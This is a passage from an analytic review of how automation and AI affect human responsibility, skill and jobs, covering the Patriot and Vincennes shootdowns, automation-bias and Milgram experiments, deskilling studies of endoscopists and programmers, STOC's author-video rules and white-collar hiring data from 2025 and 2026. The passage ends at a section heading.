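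One of Cummings's examples was a planning tool for missile strikes whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Another was APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to use it only for consultation. Cummings feared that overworked staff would come to follow its recommendations by default because they were usually right, and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to end life support.

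Cummings did not cite a doctor who had reasoned this way. Her most direct evidence came from interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But a person can partly blame a computer without excusing himself, and the students were not judging harm they had caused. The moral buffer was a hypothesis, and she wrote mostly about what could happen.

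### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Cummings opened her paper with two military disasters. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. The controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so during a battle they had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in their heads or on scratch pads.

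The other case was Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Cummings, who misdates the incidents to 2004, reports that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to the US Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war.

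Hawley (2017), a psychologist at that laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a fuller account in *Patriot Wars*. Patriot has two modes, which match two steps on Sheridan's scale. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, a task for which commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operated lower, in crowded airspace. Hawley had urged caution about the automatic mode in 1992, but the Army was pleased with Patriot's performance in the Gulf War, and his advice had no effect.

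The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the British Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification request and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado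 as its path changed. The report listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria programmed into the computer and the planning of the aircraft's route.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators also concluded that the crew had fired in what they took to be self-defence and within the rules. People who think a missile is about to hit them are hardly remote from the consequences of their decision. Cummings argued that both disasters had a more fundamental cause than confusing displays, but she had no evidence that either crew felt less responsible because a computer was involved. Sheridan's idea of mystification explains the two cases better than a moral buffer does, because the crews acted on a false picture of the situation and had little means of correcting it.

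### Following a computer that is wrong

Accidents don't show how the same people would have behaved without the computer. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, made that comparison in the laboratory with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

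Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although the correct information was on the screen. Cummings wrote that such subjects "almost always" followed wrong advice, which is too strong. All but one student followed at least one wrong direction, but only 23 percent followed all six. Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

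The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They thought it gave correct directions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Even so, those who later agreed that it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong directions followed. No other result here links a feeling of reduced responsibility so closely to careless behaviour. But the students answered the questions after the flights, so those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

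Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, though the "co-pilots" were also busy with multiplication problems. Cummings later recommended involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people often make less effort in a group, but the pairs in this experiment did no worse. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The improvement gives some support to Sheridan's hopes for education, provided that the teaching covers how people go wrong with machines as well as how the machines work.

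### Having to justify a decision

If people are careless because they do not feel answerable, making them answerable should help. Cummings describes an experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which students had to justify their strategies and results on simulated flights. They missed fewer events, followed wrong advice less often and performed better overall.

The same approach did not work on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. Telling them they would be held accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, whereas students have nothing at stake until someone asks them to explain themselves.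 Conscientious pilots may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test closer to the Patriot crews' job. Fifty-two students had to tell friend from enemy in a simulation, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who had been made accountable.

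Accountability can therefore make people more careful with a computer, at least when they would otherwise have little reason to care. It might also make them too cautious, like the refinery operators who ignored the optimizing computer.

### Milgram's experiments on distance

Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance came from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after every mistake in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were not real. Cummings wrote that 70 percent of participants refused to go on when they could see the learner, compared with 35 percent when the learner was in a remote place.

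The 70 percent belongs to a more extreme arrangement. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the numbers for each variation against Milgram's handwritten records:

| Arrangement | Went on to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
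| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Learner in another room, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 7.5% |

When the participant could see the learner but did not have to touch him, 60 percent refused. Distance still mattered, though less than Cummings's figures suggest. The large change came when the learner was in the room, since hearing him cry out through the wall changed the result by only one person in 40.

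The last row is closest to supervisory control. The participant read out the test questions while someone working with Milgram pressed the switches. Almost everyone carried on to the end. A supervisor whose machine does the harmful part of a job is in a similar position, but the supervisor instructs the machine, while Milgram's participants only helped.

Distance made it easier to go along with an authority, but other variations show that it did not make people want to cause pain. When participants could choose the level of shock themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum. According to The Psychologist, Milgram also planned for the experimenter to answer any challenge from a participant by accepting responsibility for anything that happened to the learner. Computers do not usually come with such an assurance, so the results may overstate how readily people would hand responsibility to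 one.

Haslam and colleagues also question the data. Many participants seem to have suspected that the shocks were fake, and recordings show that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder.

A recent experiment avoided some of these problems. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes how the Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 participants obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was elsewhere. The experimenter's position mattered nearly as much, with 69 of 80 obeying fully when he was in the room and 59 of 80 when he was not. Obedience was highest with the experimenter close and the learner out of sight, an arrangement that resembles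 operating a weapon by remote control with a superior officer present.

This evidence leaves open whether people at a distance act less carefully. Cummings cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found significant instances of soldiers refusing to fight hand to hand, but virtually none of people refusing to fire from far away. His finding concerns willingness to kill rather than the ability to identify the right target, which people on the scene often fail to do. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, reported that mistaken identity was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, a sniper who had just been through a firefight mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. Danger and haste can also impair judgment, and a remote operator avoids at least the danger.

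### The sense of agency

Asking people is a poor way to find out whether automation makes them feel less responsible, because most know what they are supposed to say. Some psychologists have instead measured the sense of agency, a related feeling of causing an action and its effects. One method relies on an effect called intentional binding. If people press a button on purpose and a tone follows, they judge the gap between press and tone to be shorter than if something had moved their finger for them. The shorter the gap seems, the stronger the sense of agency is supposed to be.

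Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method with 13 staff of a French aerospace laboratory, none expert at controlling aircraft. The participants watched a simulated aircraft and steered it away from others in its path, at four levels of automation based on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the lowest level, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also dialled it in, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest, the computer did everything and the participant watched. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the command and a message that the conflict was resolved. After each block of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

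With each increase in automation, the gap seemed longer and the ratings fell. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.84. At three of the four levels, participants finished with the same button press, but it felt less like their own doing when the computer had already made the choice. This matters for systems in which a computer acts only after a person approves, because the person formally makes the decision but may not experience it as theirs.

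The experiment was small, and the effect on time estimates did not appear at the shortest delay, three-quarters of a second. The more important limit is that the participants were correct when they said they had contributed less. Someone who feels that a computer did most of the work may still accept a duty to answer for the result, as a manager does for the work of staff. Nothing in the simulation could hurt anyone, and Berberian and colleagues did not ask who would be to blame if a manoeuvre failed. They also left open whether a stronger sense of agency leads to better performance. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, which reports a later experiment, does note that other researchers have suggested the loss of this sense as one reason why operators cope badly when automation fails.

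However, the comparison with managers may not be reassuring. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people who received coercive orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely. The people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted for themselves. Delegating itself may therefore weaken the sense of agency, whether the task goes to a person or a machine. The review concludes that the sense of responsibility inevitably falls too, but this goes beyond what the experiment measured.

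### Drone crews

The experience of armed drone crews suggests that distance alone does not remove the feeling of responsibility. They often work in safety, thousands of miles from their targets, yet some develop post-traumatic stress, and some have described growing attached to people they had watched. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of US Air Force pilots and found that drone pilots had about the same rate of mental health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. Both groups had reason to hide their symptoms, because a diagnosis could stop them from flying.

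One explanation is that drone crews see a great deal despite being far away. A drone can circle a house for many hours and stay to film the result of a strike, while a bomber crew soon leaves. In Milgram's experiments, too, most of the change came when participants could see the learner. Sight is not always necessary, though. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, recall Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima but suffered immense guilt.

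The distress of drone crews is evidence that killing through a screen does not feel like a video game to everyone who does it. It is weaker evidence of whether they act carefully, since many of Milgram's participants kept giving shocks despite severe stress. Distress also does not show whom a person holds responsible. It can come from night shifts or from watching violence, and someone can grieve over a death while believing that a commander made the decision.

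Cummings treated distance and automation as two parts of one buffer. Drone crews are very far from the target, but in most strikes people still choose it and fire the weapon. A Patriot crew may be only miles from its target while the computer does most of the choosing. The evidence on drone crews is therefore about distance, and leaves her claim about computers that recommend or decide largely untested.

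### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn may leave nobody to blame for what they do, which he called a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because they can know and control what it will do. But a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns may do something that neither could have predicted. If that leads to a disaster, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, even if the operator felt responsible and took care.

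Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. According to Schieman's *The Soldier's Share*, Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. He thought it would be unfair to blame the engineers or the commander for the machine's own choice, and that a machine cannot meaningfully be held accountable. Since the ethics of war require someone to answer for unjustified killing, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

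Schieman denies that there is a gap in responsibility. He argues that soldiers, like machines, do not act purely for their own ends, and that we already divide responsibility for what soldiers do. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he remained on duty. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame for leaving him there, though Green is no less guilty. He holds that a commander who sends out a machine is likewise responsible for judging whether it can tell soldiers from civilians, and that the machine carries no blame because it is only a sophisticated tool.

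This works best where there were warnings, as there were about Green, but Matthias was concerned with cases without any. Schieman answers that commanders who use such weapons take on a heavier duty to foresee what the weapons will do, so deploying an unpredictable machine can itself be a fault. That covers reckless use, but not a weapon that passes every reasonable test and then fails in a way nobody imagined. Ordinary weapons sometimes fail like that too, and according to an article from NDU Press (2020), such failures do not usually raise doubts about whether armies should own the weapons. If there is a gap in responsibility, it is probably narrower than Matthias and Sparrow thought, and it grows as machines become less predictable.

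Renic and Schwarz are more worried about what happens to the people involved. They argue that autonomous weapons would reduce killing to sorting people into categories, and so weaken the moral judgment of those who run the process. They quote Norbert Wiener, whose book about the Golem had influenced Sheridan, as warning that people whom an organization treats as "cogs and levers and rods" become parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood. Their historical evidence includes the British campaign in the Second Boer War, in which officers counted a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. This history supports the view that dividing up the work of killing dulls the conscience, but because the armies did this without computers, it cannot show how much automation would add.

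Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, institutions may blame the nearest human operator, even if he or she had little control over the failure, and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Sheridan feared nearly the opposite, that operators would wrongly blame the machine.

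The shooting down of the F-18 fits her description. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot's launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Then a radar falsely detected a ballistic missile, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18.

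An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the board judged in hindsight what the director should have seen, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Martin and his co-authors had held that responsibility requires both authority and knowledge. The tactical director had the authority, but either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or, in the rush, he had forgotten that in this mode an order to get ready would be an order to fire.

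## Skill and understanding when AI systems do the work, 2025 and 2026

The workplace studies of the 1980s did not test workers' skills. AI systems have made such tests easier, because an experimenter can let people work with one for an hour or for several months, then take it away and see what they can do alone. By late 2026 deskilling was therefore the best measured of the twelve effects on Sheridan's list. Economists can look for lost jobs in employment statistics, and one scientific conference has begun to check for something close to mystification, but there is hardly any evidence about isolation.

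People can perform poorly without AI for several reasons. A doctor who has relied on detection software for months may have lost some skill, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, and regular practice would help. A student who hands every exercise to a chatbot may never learn the skill, and needs a different way of learning. People also forget how to do things that nobody has to do by hand any more, which needs no remedy.

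### Endoscopists without their software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can now analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of the doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

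In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after working with AI.

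*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections that other doctors published. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at their job.

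A Norwegian trial shows how much the mix of patients can affect detection rates. Before and during the trial's use of the software, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 percent of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 patients in every 100 moved from the first group to the second, the overall rate would fall by six percentage points without any change in the doctors. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences between patients that appear in the records.

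In the trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

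| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced group appears to have kept some of its gain mostly because three of its seven doctors, all of whom had below-average starting rates, performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. If every doctor had repeated their starting rate, the group would still have scored about 36 percent.

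The trial also has weaknesses. Trainees normally improve over two years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Doctors had to judge for themselves whether a polyp reached 5 millimetres.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a reason why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the months when their unaided rate fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was running. The Polish doctors may have developed a habit of searching less widely, which they could drop again. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The studies make a lasting loss after a few months look doubtful, but a temporary one remains plausible wherever doctors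 have the software for some patients and not for others.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test. Teams would receive a new tool in random order, and researchers would periodically assess how everyone handled comparable cases without it. A general decline over the years would show up both in teams that had the tool and in teams still waiting for it.

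### Programmers and students who are still learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning a new skill rather than people at risk of losing one. They worked with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior. The programmers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help, and the other half had only web search and the documentation. Everyone completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz.

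The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The people with AI learned less without saving much time. They finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program does not work. Debugging is the programmer's version of what Sheridan called diagnosing, and anyone who has to check AI-written code needs to be able to do it.

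Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65 percent or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The quiz also came straight after one short session, so nobody knows whether the lower scorers would have caught up.

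Other randomized trials have given mixed results. This table draws on two overviews, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026).

| Participants | Result once they no longer had AI |
|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students who had practised with an AI tutor | Exam performance 17% lower |
| 1,222 people, in several trials, who had help with exercises | Scores about 0.42 standard deviations lower |
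| 117 university students who had help with an essay | No detectable difference in knowledge |
| 211 people who took a supervised test | Scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A loss of 0.42 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 34th from the bottom, and a gain of 0.27 would move them to about 61st.

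The trials with 1,222 people probably measured patience as well as skill. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that participants who had just lost their AI assistant without warning solved 57 percent of the fraction problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had one. They also gave up more often. A brief session with a chatbot would not make people forget how to do fractions, so they had more likely lost patience. That could be serious if it lasted, but a test on the same day cannot show whether it does.

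Most of the gain in the trial with 211 people was still there a week later. It went mainly to participants who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant. Among the 1,222 participants, the harm fell mostly on those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Both contrasts resemble the one among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, and both have the same flaw, because participants sorted themselves into the groups. For example, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for help in the first place.

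Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. This was also a short-run result, because the questions came just after the task.

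The longest record comes from China, where Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school students for 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives their main estimates: after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, their marks in closed-book exams fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so those who adopted it may have differed from the rest in ways that the analysis missed. Still, a pattern that extends to entrance examinations is hard to attribute to momentary frustration. The evidence that people fail to learn skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts lose the skills they have.

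Some of these skills may no longer be worth having. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that delegation can be harmless when the machine is reliable and the human skill is needed only in limited situations. By that standard, a programmer could forget the names of Trio's commands but should keep the ability to debug for as long as someone is responsible for the program. This standard is hard to apply to a trainee, who needs years to build a skill and cannot know how reliable the machines will be by then.

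### Checking instead of doing

Researchers have mainly studied office workers' use of AI by asking them about it, because most of these workers are not being trained or tested. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, at work. The participants described 936 examples of using it. According to PPC Land's summary, they reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves.

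Lee and colleagues also found that people's thinking shifted to verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their own work and overseeing the task as a whole. In Sheridan's terms, they had become supervisors who mostly monitored. A survey cannot show whether they did this well. Less effort also doesn't necessarily mean less skill, since people use tools partly to save effort. The link between confidence in the AI and less effort is the result most relevant to Sheridan's worries, because people who trusted the AI too much would also report less effort. But the people who trusted it may have had easier tasks, for which trust was reasonable.

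In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and examined records of how staff used Claude for programming. According to *Anthropic Study* (2025), a summary of the results, they used Claude for 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and believed it made them 50 percent more productive. They could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Their jobs had grown broader in that about 27 percent of what they did with Claude was work that nobody would have done otherwise, such as documentation and exploratory projects.

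The engineers nevertheless worried about losing skills. Another summary, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, calls this a supervision paradox, because overseeing Claude takes deep technical skill that relying on Claude too much may wear away. This is the same irony Bainbridge described. Anthropic did not test whether the engineers' skills had declined. Some engineers also worried about their jobs. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, quotes one who said, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job."

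These workers are unusual because they are employed by the firm that sells the product and are better placed than most to learn how it behaves. The productivity figures are their own estimates. The survey also became outdated quickly. In the six months leading up to it, the number of steps Claude took before a person had to intervene had roughly doubled, to about 20.

The study offers one of the few clues about isolation, since the staff's concerns included changes in how they collaborate. Zuboff had heard similar concerns from bank staff. To measure this, someone would have to record how often people talk to one another before and after they start working with AI.

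In a later survey of Claude users, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, the people who automated the most expected AI to take over more of their tasks in the coming year. They were also the most optimistic about what this would do for their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. People who dislike delegating to AI presumably do less of it, so the heaviest users are partly self-selected enthusiasts. Their optimism is still evidence against the idea that handing over work always makes it feel empty. It is weaker evidence about skill or responsibility, because Sheridan's blissfully trusting user would have given the same answers.

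### Proofs that people have yet to understand

Mathematics is a good field for studying results without understanding, because mathematicians care about the difference between the two and can describe it precisely. In September 2026, Tao published a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, but objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark.

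The medalists describe famous problems as fixed points by which mathematicians can tell how far their understanding has come. Until recently, anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. The medalists called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for insight. If a machine produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, solving a problem is no longer a reliable sign of insight, and mathematics may gain many true statements but few ideas.

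The medalists also said that supervisors often choose a problem for what the student will learn by working on it, so a student who gets the answer from an AI system has missed the purpose of the exercise. This is Shen and Tamkin's concern applied to a training that takes years. The medalists gave no figures, and statements by leading members of a profession about a threat to it call for some caution. But their point about students agrees with the more worrying of the experiments.

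Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that their objections would become less convincing over time. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups, which long predates these AI systems, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He wrote that a large group of mathematicians might have to interpret an AI system's work together, as they do with human work. The comparison is fair, except that each part of the classification had an author who understood it at the time of writing, while an AI system's proof may arrive before anyone understands any of it.

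People can come to understand an AI system's work afterward, at least for a result they care about. In the autumn of 2026 an AI system from OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that stay hard even when an approximate answer would do. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz then studied the proof closely with several other experts, including Subhash Khot and Johan Håstad, and with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. She went on to explain it at a whiteboard in two talks in Berkeley and prepared a two-hour version for Austin. Aaronson thought she probably understood the proof as well as anyone did, but few results will attract such a group of experts.

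STOC is a leading annual conference on the theory of computing. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk, and talks are one of the reasons for holding a conference. For 2027, the committee therefore let everyone use AI but required every paper's authors to provide an explanation.

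STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference withdraws any paper whose video does not arrive in time.

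Watching a video for every paper would be manageable. STOC listed 1,665 papers for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years, even though no author could submit more than five. If each paper came with a 25-minute video, the 99 committee members could divide the videos among themselves and watch each one once in about seven hours per member.

A recorded talk is an imperfect test because nobody can interrupt with a question, and an author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. But an author who studies with an AI system until he or she can explain the proof has done what the committee wanted. The organizers call the rules experiments and will not announce the accepted papers until February 2027.

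Sheridan proposed limiting automation according to what its users could understand. STOC does not limit the automation, but its rule asks people to show that they understand the results. They can do this because a proof stays the same while they study it, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to understand a plant that was changing from minute to minute.

### Jobs that employers did not fill

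Sheridan's list also included unemployment. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about people who never got a job. In November, the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report about the first step of office careers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would have predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

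The larger number depends on extending the 2005 to 2019 trend to 2026. That gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual figure was about 31.9 million. Slightly less than half of the gap is a fall in jobs since April 2023. The rest is predicted growth that did not happen, so a trend based on different years would give a different answer.

The figures do not show what caused the gap. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible reasons. The measured fall also starts only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have reorganized their offices around it. Comparing industries gives better evidence. In industries where AI use was widespread, the share of job advertisements that were for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. But technology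 firms, which use a great deal of AI, had also hired heavily during the boom.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses graduates' records to compare college subjects by how much of the related work AI can do. For new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks this strengthens the case that AI plays a part but does not rule out the slump in technology hiring as a cause.

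Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. They detected no change in employment where people used AI most, but real wages there grew more slowly, especially among the lowest paid. This is compatible with studies that do find an effect on jobs if employers have kept their existing staff and hired fewer beginners, who are a small part of any occupation. AI probably accounts for some of the missing jobs, but nobody can yet say how many.

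If employers do hire fewer beginners, the effect on skill could outlast the effect on employment. Like the automated plants that Bainbridge described, an office that gives its routine work to AI may depend on senior staff who developed their judgment by doing that work. In ten years, the office will need to replace them.

### Where the plant operator is a poor guide

The operators Sheridan described did not choose their automation and could seldom switch it off to practise. Many people who use AI have more freedom. A programmer can code for an afternoon without it, an endoscopist can leave the detection software off, and a student can ask for a hint instead of a solution. AI can also teach them, which a valve controller could not. These people therefore have more control over whether they lose a skill.

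People have to notice the risk of losing skill before they can guard against it. In the experiment described in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had worked with AI did not do reliably better than others once they were alone, yet they rated their success more highly. Among them, those who had done best with the AI tended to do worst without it. An operator who has not touched a valve for six months knows he is out of practice, but someone who has produced good work with an AI system for six months has good reason to feel competent.

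A programmer who chooses to work without AI one day a week also produces less than colleagues who use it every day. If AI raises output by half, as Anthropic's engineers believed it did for them, the difference is about 7 percent. Beginners have the most to learn, but they are also the least able to risk falling behind. An employer could make the decision for them by scheduling time without AI, much as the Norwegian researchers did with their endoscopists.

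## Responsibility when AI systems carry out tasks, 2025 and 2026

A supervisor can give up responsibility for a task at the moment of handing it over, whereas losing a skill takes months of not using it. Many people now hand tasks to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out jobs of many steps after a person gives them a goal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 percent of software developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller. Agents can record what their users approve, so researchers can now check some of what Sheridan could only suspect.

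### A goal instead of a setting

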